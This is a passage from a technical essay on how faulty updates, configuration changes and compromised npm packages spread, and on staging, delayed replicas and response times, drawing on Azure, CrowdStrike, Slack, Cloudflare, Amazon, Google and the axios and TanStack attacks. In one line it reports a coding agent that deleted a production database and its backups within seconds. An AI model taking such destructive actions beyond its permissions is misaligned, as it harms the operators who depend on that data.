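A fast version looks at the hour before and after each change and decides in about 5 minutes. A slower version examines up to 30 days of data and takes about 3 hours.

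Over eight months in 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in the software that runs on Azure's machines. It stopped 99.2% of suspicious rollouts before they reached production, and no bad rollout of this kind caused a major outage. Gandalf also cut the time for a full rollout by more than half because release managers no longer had to gather approvals by email.

Gandalf judged more than 1,200 regional deployments of Azure's management services. It raised 39 alerts, 2 of them false, and missed 2 real faults. Li and colleagues report that it caught 99.8% of faults, but by these counts it caught 37 of 39, or about 95%. The 99.8% figure seems to be the share of approved deployments that were sound.

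People could still overrule the monitor. Gandalf once stopped an update to the service that sets up customers' virtual machines. The team responsible was sure from experience that the faults had another cause, and the release manager let the rollout continue. Gandalf stopped it again at the next stage. This time the team investigated, found that its update had caused the faults, and had a fix in place by the time customers at that stage reported problems.

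### Faults that staging misses

One Azure update installed new network drivers but missed the matching firmware on one version of the hardware, and machines crashed 24 to 72 hours later. The slower version of Gandalf caught the fault because the rollout was still at an early stage. But most Azure rollouts finished in less than 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours, so a fault that takes a day to appear would show up only after the rollout was over.

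Other faults depend on rare data. If a fault affects a share $q$ of requests, the chance that $n$ requests reveal it is

$$P = 1-(1-q)^n.$$

AWS, for example, may require at least 100 requests of a certain type before a rollout continues. With 100 requests, there is a more than 99% chance of revealing a fault that affects one request in 20, but only a 1% chance of revealing one that affects one in 10,000. Raising that 1% to 95% would take about 30,000 requests in the first stage. However long that stage lasts, it cannot reveal a fault if the data that trigger it do not exist yet.

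Staging also offers little protection when the first machine damages something that the others share. The formula $H = f \times N$ applies only when a faulty machine harms no one but its own users. If the machine writes bad records to a database that every machine reads, all $N$ can fail while the rollout is still on its first machine, and restoring the old program does not repair the records. AWS checks for this before production by running the old and new versions side by side to see whether the new one writes data that the old one cannot read.

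Damage to stored data can also lead the monitor to the wrong cause. A faulty update to one of Azure's background programs deleted an important folder, but nothing failed until a customer later updated an operating system, which needed the folder. Gandalf attributed the failure to the customer's update.

### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's failure originated in a version of Falcon that the company released in February 2024 to detect a new type of attack. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the definition of the detection rules listed 21 fields, but the program supplied values for only 20. The mismatch did no harm as long as the rules accepted any value in the 21st field, because the program then did not need to read it. All 12 automated test cases used such rules, and so did the first four sets that CrowdStrike released.

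On 19 July a new set of rules required a particular value in the 21st field. The program that checked rules before release was written on the assumption that Falcon would supply 21 values, so it passed the new rules. The next time Windows reported a certain kind of routine activity on customers' machines, Falcon tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20 and reached invalid memory. Because Falcon runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, the error crashed the whole computer.

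| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February | CrowdStrike releases the version of Falcon with the miscount |
| 5 March | The new type of rule passes a stress test, and the first set goes out |
| 8 to 24 April | Three more sets go out and work normally |
| 19 July, 04:09 UTC | Two more sets go to all customers, one of them faulty |
| 19 July, 05:27 UTC | CrowdStrike withdraws the faulty rules |
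| 22 July | CrowdStrike introduces automated repair |
| 29 July, 5 p.m. Pacific time | About 99% of Falcon installations on Windows are online |

The times for 19 July come from CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Neither of the company's reports gives the time of the first alarm, so the 78 minutes cannot be divided into time spent detecting the problem, deciding what to do and stopping the update. Computers that were offline throughout, or came online after 05:27, were not affected. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number affected at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to companies that run essential services. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled operations, and some emergency call centres stopped working. The insurer Parametrix estimated the losses at $5.4 billion.

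Withdrawing the faulty file protected only machines that had not yet downloaded it. The file remained on the others' disks, and Falcon's kernel component loads early in start-up, so many of them crashed again when they restarted, before they could receive a correction over the network.

At first, somebody had to go to each computer, restart it, delete the file and start it again. If that took ten minutes a machine, 8.5 million machines would need about 1.4 million hours of work. Organisations with few technicians and many scattered sites struggled most. CrowdStrike next offered a USB disk that deleted the file automatically, and then a remote method that needed no visit. Meyers told the hearing that most of the recovery came after the remote method was introduced.

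The 99% figure for 29 July compares the number of Falcon installations online on Windows with the number the week before. It includes machines that never crashed, so the recovery rate among those that did could be lower. The number online also normally varies by about 1% from week to week, which makes the figure less precise.

Staging would have limited the damage here, because the fault appeared almost at once on any Windows machine running an affected version of Falcon. A first stage of 1% would have crashed about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million, and a trial on CrowdStrike's own computers might have prevented any crashes among customers. Staging did not catch the miscount when it was released in February, because no rule yet existed to expose it.

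CrowdStrike now sends rules to its own machines first, then to early adopters, then to general users. *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (2024) adds that customers can now wait longer for an update or refuse it, and CrowdStrike cannot overrule them, even in an emergency. The company also corrected the miscount, added a check that stops Falcon reading past the end of the list, and began testing every new set of rules inside the program that reads it.

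Rolling out updates in stages delays protection for customers who are waiting for the newest rules. At 10 to 12 updates a day, a rollout as slow as Amazon's would have about 50 updates in progress at any moment. These are good reasons to keep the waits between stages short, but not to skip stages when a fault can crash a machine within minutes.

Meyers said he did not believe that treating such updates as code was standard in the industry. Amazon and Google had described doing so years earlier, though for their own servers rather than for other people's computers. Cloudflare, which runs a large content-delivery network, began staging configuration changes only later. Representative Eric Swalwell reminded the hearing that Symantec, another security company, had crashed customers' computers with a faulty update in 2007, and had then begun releasing updates in steps and built a way to automatically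 restore a machine to a working state.

### Why a replica is not a backup

Staging limits how many machines receive a bad change. It cannot be applied in the same way to a replicated database, because the copies must hold the same records for one machine to take over at once when another fails. But replicas copy a mistaken deletion just as they copy a correct entry. Five replicas that apply every change within a second protect a company against disk failures, but a single mistaken command to delete all the data would empty all five within that second.

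A backup is a copy that later changes do not alter, so a nightly backup can be missing up to a day's work. A *delayed replica* is a compromise that receives the record of every change immediately but waits a fixed time $L$ before applying it.

Suppose the delay $L$ is one hour and someone deletes a customer table at 12:00. The ordinary replicas lose the table within a second, while the delayed replica keeps it until 13:00. If the operators pause the delayed replica at 12:40, they can apply the waiting changes up to just before the deletion and copy the table back, without losing any customer records entered before noon.

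This works only if

$$t_{detect} + t_{decide} + t_{stop} < L,$$

where stopping means pausing the delayed replica. A longer delay gives people more time but makes recovery slower, because more changes are waiting. If the replica can apply an hour of changes in 6 minutes, a delay of one hour adds up to 6 minutes to the recovery and a delay of 24 hours adds up to 2 hours 24 minutes.

A delayed replica would not have saved Azure's missing folder if nobody noticed the loss until after the delay $L$ had passed. A replica is also useless if the command that deletes the original can delete it too. The coding agent that erased a production database in about nine seconds also erased the backups. The delayed copy therefore needs separate permissions, so that whoever can delete the original cannot delete the copy.

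Services can also delay a deletion by keeping the deleted item recoverable for a time. When the messaging company Slack deleted two sets of security keys during an outage in September 2021, it could have recovered only one. Amazon's system would have replaced the other with a new pair that did not match the old signatures. By then, however, old copies of a different record were causing most of the problems.

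### Slack and the 24-hour record

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as slack.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. A computer normally sends a query to a *resolver*, a server that looks up the answer and keeps a copy. Every record has a set lifetime, and the resolver reuses its copy until that time runs out.

Slack wanted to add DNSSEC, which uses digital signatures to prevent tampering with DNS answers. The owner of a domain signs its records, and the directory for all .com names publishes a DS record, which marks the domain as signed. A resolver that checks signatures and holds the DS record rejects any answer for that domain without a valid signature.

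Slack's *The Case of the Recursive Resolvers* describes three attempts to enable DNSSEC for slack.com. Engineers abandoned the first two, on 7 and 8 September, before publishing the DS record, and they removed the signatures without trouble. On 30 September they signed the records again, waited three hours, repeated their tests and published the DS record. All their monitors showed success. Soon afterwards, some customers reported that they could not find Slack's servers.

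Slack's engineers withdrew the DS record. After nearly an hour the number of errors had not changed, so they also removed the signatures to return to the last working setup. This made the outage much worse, because resolvers that had cached the DS record still required signatures and rejected every answer for slack.com. DS records in the .com directory have a cache lifetime of 24 hours, which Slack could not shorten. The engineers had understood from experts that resolvers did not cache the record at all.

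In general, if an operator withdraws a bad record after a time $D$ and its lifetime is $L$, the last cached copy can survive until

$$T_{end} = D + L.$$

Copies with a fixed lifetime can all remain for hours and then expire close together, unlike the gradual decline described by the clean-up formula given earlier. If a record with a lifetime of 24 hours is public for one hour, and each resolver fetches it once in that hour, no copy expires for the first 23 hours after the withdrawal, and all of them expire in the 24th. An operator who sees no improvement after an hour, as Slack's engineers did, may wrongly conclude that the correction has failed and try something more drastic.

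An operator can shorten the wait by clearing the caches, if their owners cooperate. Slack's staff cleared Google's and Cloudflare's caches through public web pages and asked large internet providers to clear theirs. Google kept DS records for at most 6 hours anyway. Most customers could connect again within hours, but users of smaller resolvers had to wait for the cached copies to expire. The outage lasted 24 hours and affected fewer than 1% of Slack's online users.

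Slack had cautiously added DNSSEC to all its other public domains first, and the critical ones had worked for at least a month. Those domains could not reveal a bug in how Amazon's DNS service handled signed wildcard records, because only slack.com had a wildcard record, a single entry that answers for any name without an entry of its own. When a computer requested a newer type of address that Slack did not use, the reply omitted the fact that an ordinary address existed. Some resolvers cached this reply and then returned answers to other users indicating that there was no address at all. Slack could not try DNSSEC on a small part of slack.com because it covers a whole domain at once.

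Amazon's web console shows a warning to anyone about to remove the signatures. Slack's engineers did not see it because they made the change through Terraform, a tool that sends instructions directly to Amazon's systems.

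## Global configuration failures, 2025–2026

Between June and December 2025, Google and Amazon each had an outage that disrupted services around the world, and Cloudflare had two. All four began with a change to data or settings. The table uses the companies' detailed published timelines to compare how long each part of the response took. Times below the first row are measured from the first harm.

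| | Google, 12 June | Amazon, 20 October | Cloudflare, 18 November | Cloudflare, 5 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First harm | 10:49 PDT | 23:48 PDT on 19 October | 11:28 UTC | 08:47 UTC |
| Alarm or first response | Within 2 min | No exact time | 3 min | 3 min |
| Correct diagnosis | Within 10 min | 50 min | 2 h 9 min | No exact time |
| Stop | 40 min | 2 h 37 min | 2 h 56 min | 25 min |
| Full recovery | 3 h | 14 h 32 min | 5 h 38 min | 25 min |

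These figures are approximate. Cloudflare (2025) gives both 11:20 and 11:28 as the start of the November failures. Some services also remained down after the reported "full recovery". Google's last affected product, a service for running AI models, came back about seven and a half hours after the start, according to Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), a copy of Google's status updates. Some Amazon customers waited 28 hours for their data warehouses to recover.

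### Where the bad data came from

A program probably introduced the blank fields that crashed Google's request checks. Google (2025) first blamed an "invalid automated quota update" (a quota limits how much a customer may use). The full report, reprinted by Ventrata, mentions only a policy change and does not identify who or what made it. Google froze "manual policy pushes" afterwards, so people could evidently change policies too.

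At Amazon, two copies of the same program got in each other's way. DynamoDB, a database service that many other Amazon services depend on, spreads its traffic over a large and changing set of machines. One program, the planner, regularly draws up a plan of which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the enactor, work independently to publish the newest plan in DNS, so that customers' computers can find those machines. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains what went wrong in US-East-1, the company's region in Northern Virginia:

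1. One enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile the planner produced many newer plans, and a second enactor published one of them.
3. The first enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main address and published its old plan over the newer one. Its check was by then out of date.
4. The second enactor, which was clearing away old plans, deleted this one, and with it every machine address for DynamoDB in the region.

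The deletion also left every enactor unable to publish a new plan, so engineers had to repair the record by hand. Amazon ran three enactors so that the service could survive the loss of one, but having more than one made the clash possible.

Programs that needed DynamoDB looked up its address, found an empty DNS record and failed immediately, even though nothing had pushed that record out to other machines. Some of the harm went beyond the region, because one Amazon service contacted servers in Northern Virginia to check logins for customers everywhere.

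Cloudflare's November outage came from a file that a program rebuilt every five minutes and sent to the whole network. The file lists the traits, or features, that a machine-learning model uses to judge whether a request comes from a person or a bot. At 11:05 Cloudflare changed the permissions on the database behind the file, which made a second set of tables visible. The program's query did not specify which set to read, so it began to return duplicates. These increased the number of features in the file from about 60 to more than 200, and 200 was the most that Cloudflare's proxy, the software that handles web traffic, had room for.

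The newer version of the proxy crashed when it read the file. The older version kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots also blocked real people.

Cloudflare was making the permissions change one part of the database at a time, but this gave no protection because a file built from any part went to every machine. A staged rollout limits damage only if the results of the change are staged too.

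People made the December change themselves. Cloudflare was enlarging the memory in which its firewall inspects requests, to protect more customers from a critical flaw that researchers had disclosed in React, a popular framework for building websites. It released the larger size in stages. An internal testing tool could not handle that size, so engineers turned the tool off, using a system that reaches every server within seconds. They followed the standard procedure for a "killswitch", which disables a misbehaving rule. Nobody had used the killswitch on this type of rule before, and doing so set off a bug that had been in the older proxy for years. Websites that accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's traffic returned errors (Cloudflare, 2025).

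*Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a post on the engineer's blog Surfing Complexity, pointed out that the work was meant to protect customers and the killswitch was meant to improve reliability.

None of the companies blamed an AI agent. But in two of the outages, and probably in Google's too, software wrote or published the bad data without a person looking at it first. An agent with those permissions could do the same.

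### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

In November, one of Cloudflare's automated tests failed three minutes after the first errors. Engineers were investigating a minute later and took two hours to find the cause.

The gradual permissions change made the failure harder to diagnose. Every five minutes the program might query a part of the database that had the new permissions or one that did not, so the network kept failing and recovering. Internal errors rarely behave like that, and Cloudflare had recently faced a series of very large attacks. Its public status page, which runs entirely on other companies' equipment, also went down by coincidence, and this persuaded some engineers that an attacker was at work. Others concentrated on Workers KV, a storage service that showed the first symptoms but was failing only because it depended on the proxy.

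After the first errors, detection took 3 minutes, diagnosis took 126 and stopping the bad files took 47, for a total of 176 minutes. Instant detection would have saved 3 minutes. Diagnosing the problem as quickly as Google did, in about 8 minutes, would have cut the total to 58.

At 13:05, half an hour before they identified the file, engineers did reduce errors by making Workers KV and the login service bypass the newer proxy. They might have done better by freezing all automatic updates at a moment when the network was working. That would have kept a good file in place even if no one knew which file was at fault, though bot detection would have become slightly outdated. Similarly, Knight Capital's engineers could have disconnected the router in 2012 before they understood what was wrong.

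Google's new code included a switch to turn it off, but preparing and applying that switch still took most of the 40 minutes.

Cloudflare's December outage was short partly because the same fast system that spread the change could also reverse it. The bad setting took about a minute to reach the whole network, and so did the correction. The 21 minutes between the alarm and the reversal were the slow part. Staging should therefore apply to new changes, while a return to the previous setting stays fast. (Knight's case is the exception, since its previous version contained the fault.)

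### Why recovery took hours

The original fault lasted for less than a fifth of the Amazon outage. DynamoDB's addresses were back at 2:25 a.m., and the empty records had expired from caches within 15 minutes. But by then EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines, had developed separate problems.

EC2's management software checks every physical server every few minutes and holds a "lease" on each one it has checked. It cannot start new virtual machines on a server without a lease. The checks needed DynamoDB, so leases ran out during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, the software tried to renew them all at once. It had so many to renew that requests expired before it could finish them, then went back into the queue and added to the load. AWS calls this congestive collapse, and its engineers had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 a.m. they limited new work and began restarting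 the management machines, and by 5:28 every server had a lease again.

New virtual machines could now start, but a backlog delayed the settings that connected them to the network. Another automatic system tested these machines, could not reach them and removed them from service. It put the machines back when their settings arrived, and the constant switching overloaded the system until it began to remove healthy capacity too. Engineers turned off this automatic response at 9:36 a.m., which ended the connection errors. Amazon later decided to limit how much capacity one load balancer, a machine that distributes traffic, can remove in this way. It also disabled the planner and the enactors worldwide until it had fixed them.

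An automatic stop can thus spread harm when the measurement that triggers it is wrong. Its actions need a limit, especially during a recovery, when healthy machines may look broken.

Google's restarting servers overloaded their database in much the same way. The usual remedy is *randomised exponential backoff*, in which each server waits a random time before trying again and the possible wait doubles after every failure. Google's program did not do this, so engineers had to limit the restarts manually.

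The outages also disabled tools needed to respond to them. Google's public status page ran on the systems that had failed, and the company posted its first notice about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers also lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud. The *Incident Review* (2025) from GitLab, which hosts software projects, records almost three hours of disruption to services that depended on Google. Cloudflare's November outage broke the test that checks whether a person is logging in, so many customers could not reach their settings to work around the problem. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the company's security controls kept staff from the tools they needed for the repair in both outages.

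### Code Orange: Fail Small

On 19 December 2025 Cloudflare announced a programme, "Code Orange: Fail Small", which took priority over all other work. The company already released software in stages, first to its own employees, then to free users, then to growing shares of its customers, but it sent settings through Quicksilver, which reaches 90% of servers within seconds. Cloudflare acknowledged that this speed was useful in many cases but rarely necessary.

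Cloudflare aimed to finish the work by the end of March 2026 and announced on 1 May that it was complete (Cloudflare, 2026). The work had three main parts.

The first is gradual release of configuration. A new system, Snapstone, packages a setting or data file, sends it to a small part of the network and monitors the results. If they get worse, it automatically restores the previous version. Teams could release configuration gradually before, but each had to do much of the work itself, and practice varied. Snapstone can handle both a data file like November's and a single switch like December's.

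Cloudflare also changed its programs so that when they receive an unreadable file, they keep using the last good version where possible. If there is none, a program either *fails open*, letting traffic through without the check, or *fails closed*, blocking the traffic. Cloudflare chose between these case by case. Failing open makes sense for a bot score, since a few extra bots do less harm than a website going down. For a check on who may read private records, failing closed would usually be safer.

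The last part is emergency access. Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own products, so an outage could lock out the people trying to end it. Engineers built backup access routes to 18 important services, and more than 200 staff practised using them on 7 April 2026.

To avoid repeating mistakes, Cloudflare also wrote down its engineering rules and had AI reviewers check all code against them. One rule bans the coding shortcut that let an oversized file cause November's crash. When an AI reviewer finds a possible violation, a person must also review the code.

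Cloudflare says its system would now catch the November change after it had affected only a small percentage of traffic. The company is judging its own work, but the claim is plausible because the fault appeared soon after a machine received the file. Keeping the last good version helps only when a program can tell that the new one is bad. A file of the right size with wrong contents would get through. In November, the older proxy scored every visitor as a bot but produced no errors, so a monitor that counted only errors would have missed the problem.

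Google promised similar changes after its own outage. It said it would make the request checks fail open, and would copy global data in steps "regardless of the business need" for speed.

### The outage of 20 February 2026

Work on the Code Orange programme caused an outage. Some customers bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare, which announces them to other networks so that they know where to send traffic. Employees used to remove the addresses by hand when a customer wanted to stop. Cloudflare considered this risky and wrote a program to do it.

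A Cloudflare program was supposed to filter its request to the address database so that it received only the blocks of addresses, or prefixes, that were waiting for deletion. Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that the program sent the filter's name without a value. The database software ignored the empty filter and returned every prefix, and the program began to delete them all.

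| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17:56 | The program starts deleting prefixes |
| 18:13 | Engineers respond to failures on one of Cloudflare's own websites |
| 18:21 | The team responsible for the address system gets the alert |
| 18:46 | An engineer stops the program |
| 19:19 | Cloudflare tells customers how to restore their own prefixes |
| 23:03 | Engineers restore the last prefixes |

By 18:46 the program had deleted about 1,100 prefixes, a quarter of the 4,306 that customers had brought. It worked through the list at an average of 22 a minute and would have needed more than three hours to delete them all. As with downloads from a package registry, the harm grew in proportion to the delay. The program deleted roughly 180 prefixes in the 8 minutes it took to reach the right team.

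Recovery was slow because Cloudflare ran its live operations from the same database that held customers' settings, and had no quick way to return it to an earlier state. Most customers could restore their prefixes with a switch on their dashboard. About 300 prefixes had also lost the settings that connected them to Cloudflare's products, and engineers had to send those settings to every machine again.

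Code Orange's safeguards were unfinished in February, so the outage is not evidence that the completed safeguards fail. But it involved a kind of error that gradual release of files does not obviously catch. The program made an abnormal number of separate deletions, each of which looked like an ordinary customer request. Tuber and Trumic therefore announced a further safeguard, an automatic stop for changes that are too fast or too broad. A hypothetical limit of 50 prefix withdrawals in ten minutes, for example, would have stopped this program in less than three minutes. In May, Cloudflare said that its finished work would have avoided the two outages of 2025, but it did not say this about the February outage.

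The case also complicates the argument for replacing manual steps, because a mistake by an employee who handles one request at a time will usually affect one customer, while the program applied a single mistake to everyone. Cloudflare's tests had covered the steps a customer would take, but not what happened when the program acted on its own.

A week later Google had another failure, this time in a safety filter that is a single point of failure for its Gemini AI models because they all share it. Google Cloud (2026) reports that a configuration change reduced the filter's capacity for some requests, and customers began to receive errors at 04:37 Pacific time. An automatic alarm went off after 17 minutes, and engineers restored full service after almost two hours by undoing the change and adding capacity.

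### Urgent changes and slow releases

As with CrowdStrike's detection rules, releasing a security fix in stages leaves some machines unprotected for longer, and once a flaw is public, attackers know to look for it.

A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let $p$ be the chance that a fix is faulty and $B$ the loss per machine if it is. Let $a$ be the chance per hour that attackers break into an unprotected machine, and $C$ the loss when they do. Staging delays the fix by $W$ hours on average, and a faulty fix then reaches only a share $f$ of the machines. Staging is the better choice if

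$$(1-f)\,p\,B > a\,W\,C.$$

Suppose one fix in 1,000 is faulty, and a faulty fix costs $1,000 for each machine it reaches. Suppose also that attackers break into one unprotected machine in 100,000 each hour, at a cost of $10,000 per break-in. Releasing fixes to 1% of machines first then saves about 99 cents a machine and costs 10 cents a machine for every hour of waiting, so staging saves money if the average wait is under about ten hours. If AI tools make attacks ten times as frequent, the limit falls to about one hour. The formula probably understates the benefit of staging, since losing every machine at once is worse than losing them one by one.

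A rollout stage of only a few minutes can be worth the delay. It would have caught the December fault, which appeared on the affected machines as soon as the setting arrived.

The December outage is in many ways a poor example of the conflict between urgency and gradual rollout, because Cloudflare did stage the urgent change, which gave its firewall more memory. The network broke because of a minor change that turned off a testing tool with no effect on customers. That change reached the whole network within seconds because the system for such settings had no slower option. Cloudflare still attributed the incident to the need to get ahead of attackers, and that pressure may well have made engineers less willing to wait.

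### The outages of November 2026

The conflict became a political issue in November 2026, when several outages hit the United States within about a week. Microsoft's email and office services failed, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded flights nationwide. JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) also had problems.

The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack caused them (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). Hackers did breach an unclassified CIA system that month, but that was a break-in rather than one of these outages. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) collected the organisations' differing explanations. Microsoft cited a months-old bug, heavier traffic and reduced server capacity. The FAA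 said a flood of network traffic had destabilised old equipment. Chase blamed an internal software bug that delayed payments involving other banks.

Many reports instead attributed the outages to hurried patches for flaws that AI had found, though the evidence for this is mostly second-hand. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, linked botched patches to the outages at the NSA and at banks.

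*The Washington Sun* reported that bank executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress the same thing. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that this came from three unnamed people and that Stanciuc's publication had not verified it. Chase's "internal software bug" could mean a faulty patch but does not confirm one. The explanations from Microsoft and the FAA do not mention AI-found flaws.

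Some engineers doubted that AI had much to do with the outages. Liz Fong-Jones, of the monitoring company Honeycomb, told Walker that these were cascading failures of a kind that has existed for decades. Microsoft's servers, for example, became overloaded as they tried to recover, much as happened with Amazon's leases and Google's restarts in 2025. The cluster of outages may also have been less unusual than it seemed. Americans sent the outage tracker Downdetector nearly 6 million problem reports in a week, the most in a year, but it counted only three major outages in 30 days, compared with the typical five.

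The evidence that patching has grown is stronger than the evidence that it contributed to these outages. Microsoft's monthly update in October 2026 fixed about 1,400 security flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier, and Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own staff with patches. Even if each fix is as safe as before, a larger number of them raises the risk. If one in 1,000 breaks something important and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in a month rises from about 16% with 170 fixes to 75% with 1,400.

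Cliff Steinhauer of the non-profit National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test updates fully, because attackers can exploit a known flaw during the delay. He expects the number of patches to peak and then fall as companies repair the underlying faults. Until then, he considers some disruption acceptable, just as it is better to close a cracked bridge for repairs than to let it collapse.

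## Package registries, 2016–2026

A bad version of a package spreads only as fast as machines pull it from the registry. Programs now do much of the installing, so it can spread faster than people install software. In two of the 2026 attacks, an outside machine was running the bad version within 90 seconds of its publication.

### How one publication becomes many installs

A JavaScript project lists the packages it needs, usually with a range of acceptable versions. The range "^2.2.0", for example, accepts any later version that begins with 2. Projects can therefore pick up corrections without anyone editing the list, but they can pick up bad versions the same way. Attackers who took over an npm account in May 2026 numbered their version of the package @antv/s2-vue 2.4.0, although the latest genuine version was 2.2.0. Any project with a permissive range would fetch it at the next install,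 according to Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks.

A lock file keeps a project from automatically installing a faulty new release by recording the exact version of every package the project uses. The protection lasts until somebody updates the lock file, which may happen while the faulty release is still available.

Packages also depend on other packages. About 174,000 npm packages depend on axios, which programs use to send requests over the web, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026). Many people therefore install axios without choosing it and may not know they have it.

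Most software companies run build servers, which assemble and test a program after every change. Builds often start on a clean machine and download their packages again. A package can include an install script, a small program that npm has traditionally run automatically during installation, so a bad version's code can run before anyone has opened the package.

Many companies put a private mirror between their machines and the public registry. The mirror fetches a package version the first time someone requests it, then serves the saved copy to everyone who requests it later.

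### Left-pad and event-stream

On 22 March 2016 the programmer Azer Koçulu removed more than 250 packages from npm after a dispute over a package's name. One of them was left-pad, 11 lines of code that add characters to the start of text. Widely used tools depended on it, often through several other packages, and builds failed around the world.

Another programmer published a replacement within about ten minutes, but it had a different version number, and many projects required the exact version that was missing. npm restored the original after about two and a half hours.

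When Koçulu removed left-pad from npm, he meant to leave the registry, not to break other people's software. Everyone affected knew at once that something was wrong, and restoring the package ended the problem. npm then restricted authors' ability to remove packages that others depend on. The restriction was a sensible response, but ten years later it delayed the removal of malicious packages.

In 2018, malicious code in a dependency of the npm package event-stream went unreported for about six weeks, during which npm recorded millions of downloads. The package's author had handed it to a volunteer who offered to maintain it. The volunteer added the dependency in September and the malicious code in early October.

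The code acted only inside Copay, a bitcoin wallet, where it tried to steal customers' keys. Everyone else's software worked normally. A developer found the code while tracing a warning about an outdated function it used, so its discovery within six weeks was partly luck.

### Chalk, debug and Shai-Hulud

By 2025 several security companies were automatically scanning new npm packages. On 8 September that year, a maintainer entered login details on a fake npm website, and an attacker used them to publish malicious versions of 18 packages with more than 2 billion combined weekly downloads. They included chalk, which colours text in a terminal, and debug, which prints diagnostic messages. The malicious code redirected cryptocurrency payments made in a web browser. Scanners flagged the new versions within minutes, most were gone after about two hours, and the known thefts were small.

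A week later came Shai-Hulud, a worm named after the giant sandworms in the novel *Dune*. It infected more than 500 packages in a few days by repeating a short cycle:

1. Somebody installs an infected package, which runs the worm.
2. The worm looks on that machine for credentials that allow publishing to npm.
3. It publishes an infected version of every package those credentials cover.
4. Other people install the new versions.

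The pull formula given earlier, $H = r \times p \times D$, can be extended to show when such a worm grows. If a share $s$ of those installs exposes a usable credential, and each credential covers $m$ more packages, one infected package leads to

$$R = r \times p \times D \times s \times m$$

others. As with Code Red, the outbreak keeps growing only if $R$ is above 1.

Take the package from the earlier example, with 20 installs of the newest version a minute. If one install in 1,000 exposes a credential, and each credential covers 10 packages, then $R$ is 0.2 for every minute of delay. Removing bad versions within 5 minutes would end the outbreak, while an hour's delay would let each infected package produce 12 more. If each credential covered 100 packages, the limit would be 30 seconds. (These numbers are invented, and real packages differ enormously in popularity.)

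The formula also shows that a registry can slow a worm without detecting it, by reducing $s$. After Shai-Hulud, GitHub, which owns npm, announced stricter login checks and shorter lifetimes for publishing credentials. It also encouraged *trusted publishing*, in which npm gives a project's build system a temporary credential for each release, so there is no permanent one to steal.

### Axios, 31 March 2026

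The axios attackers targeted the package's lead maintainer for about two weeks. They posed as the founder of a real company, invited the maintainer to a convincing Slack workspace, and arranged a video meeting. During the meeting, the maintainer saw a message that some software was out of date, and the "update" gave the attackers control of the computer. This account comes from the maintainer's post-mortem, which Solar Designer copied to a security mailing list in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (2026).

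At 23:59 UTC on 30 March the attackers published a malicious package called plain-crypto-js. A scanner run by the security company Socket flagged it six minutes later. At 00:21 the attackers published a version of axios that depended on it, and 39 minutes later they published a second version for projects still using an older series. Huntress, a company that monitors customers' computers, saw the first infection 89 seconds after the first axios release.

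A scanner had flagged the harmful code 16 minutes before axios began to spread it. The attack went ahead because no process linked the scanner's warning to npm's decisions. No one could have told from a warning about an unknown package that one of the most popular packages on npm was about to include it. But a rule holding back any new release with a flagged dependency would have stopped both axios versions.

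People took much longer to act. Huntress's analysts noticed a suspicious file on several customers' machines at 01:49. The maintainer's post-mortem puts the first public warning at around 01:00, but Datadog Security Labs' timeline has the first report on GitHub at 02:19. The attackers also controlled the maintainer's GitHub account and used it to delete the early reports.

Another axios maintainer, known as DigitalBrainJS, began responding at 01:38 but had fewer permissions than the stolen account. DigitalBrainJS could not lock the attackers out or stop them from undoing repairs, and had to contact npm. Joe Desimone, an outside researcher at the security company Elastic, was also struggling to reach the registry. According to Huntress' *axios npm Compromise*, he posted on X that he needed somebody from npm's security team "NOW".

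npm removed the axios versions at 03:15 by the maintainer's account, and around 03:40 by Datadog's. Endor Labs, another security company, puts the exposure of the first version at about three and a half hours, which implies a slightly later time still. All of them agree on roughly three hours or a little more.

Huntress found that axios had set up trusted publishing for its main series, but its release process still supplied an old permanent credential, and npm used that credential when it received both. This suggests that axios had not adopted every defence the security community recommended, contrary to VentureBeat's report.

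### TanStack, 11 May 2026

TanStack is a family of free packages for building websites. Its maintainers used trusted publishing. The attacker got in through a shared build cache, without stealing a publishing password.

A build cache stores packages that a build server has already downloaded, so that the next build can start sooner. At TanStack, test builds, which ran changes proposed by anyone on the internet, shared a cache with release builds, which published the finished packages. The maintainers had given test builds read-only permission to keep them harmless, but on GitHub that setting does not prevent writing to the cache. An outsider's test build could therefore leave altered files in the cache for the next release build to use.

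TanStack's *Postmortem*, written by Tanner Linsley on the day of the attack, gives the timeline.

| Time on 11 May (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:49 | The attacker proposes a change to TanStack's code |
| 11:29 | A test build of the change saves altered files in the cache |
| 11:31 | The attacker withdraws the change, but the cache keeps the files |
| 19:15 | A maintainer accepts an unrelated change, which starts a release build |
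| 19:20 | The first malicious versions appear on npm |
| 19:26 | A second version of each package appears |
| About 19:50 | An outside researcher reports the attack publicly and to npm |
| About 20:00 | The maintainers begin to respond |
| About 20:30 | They email npm's security team |
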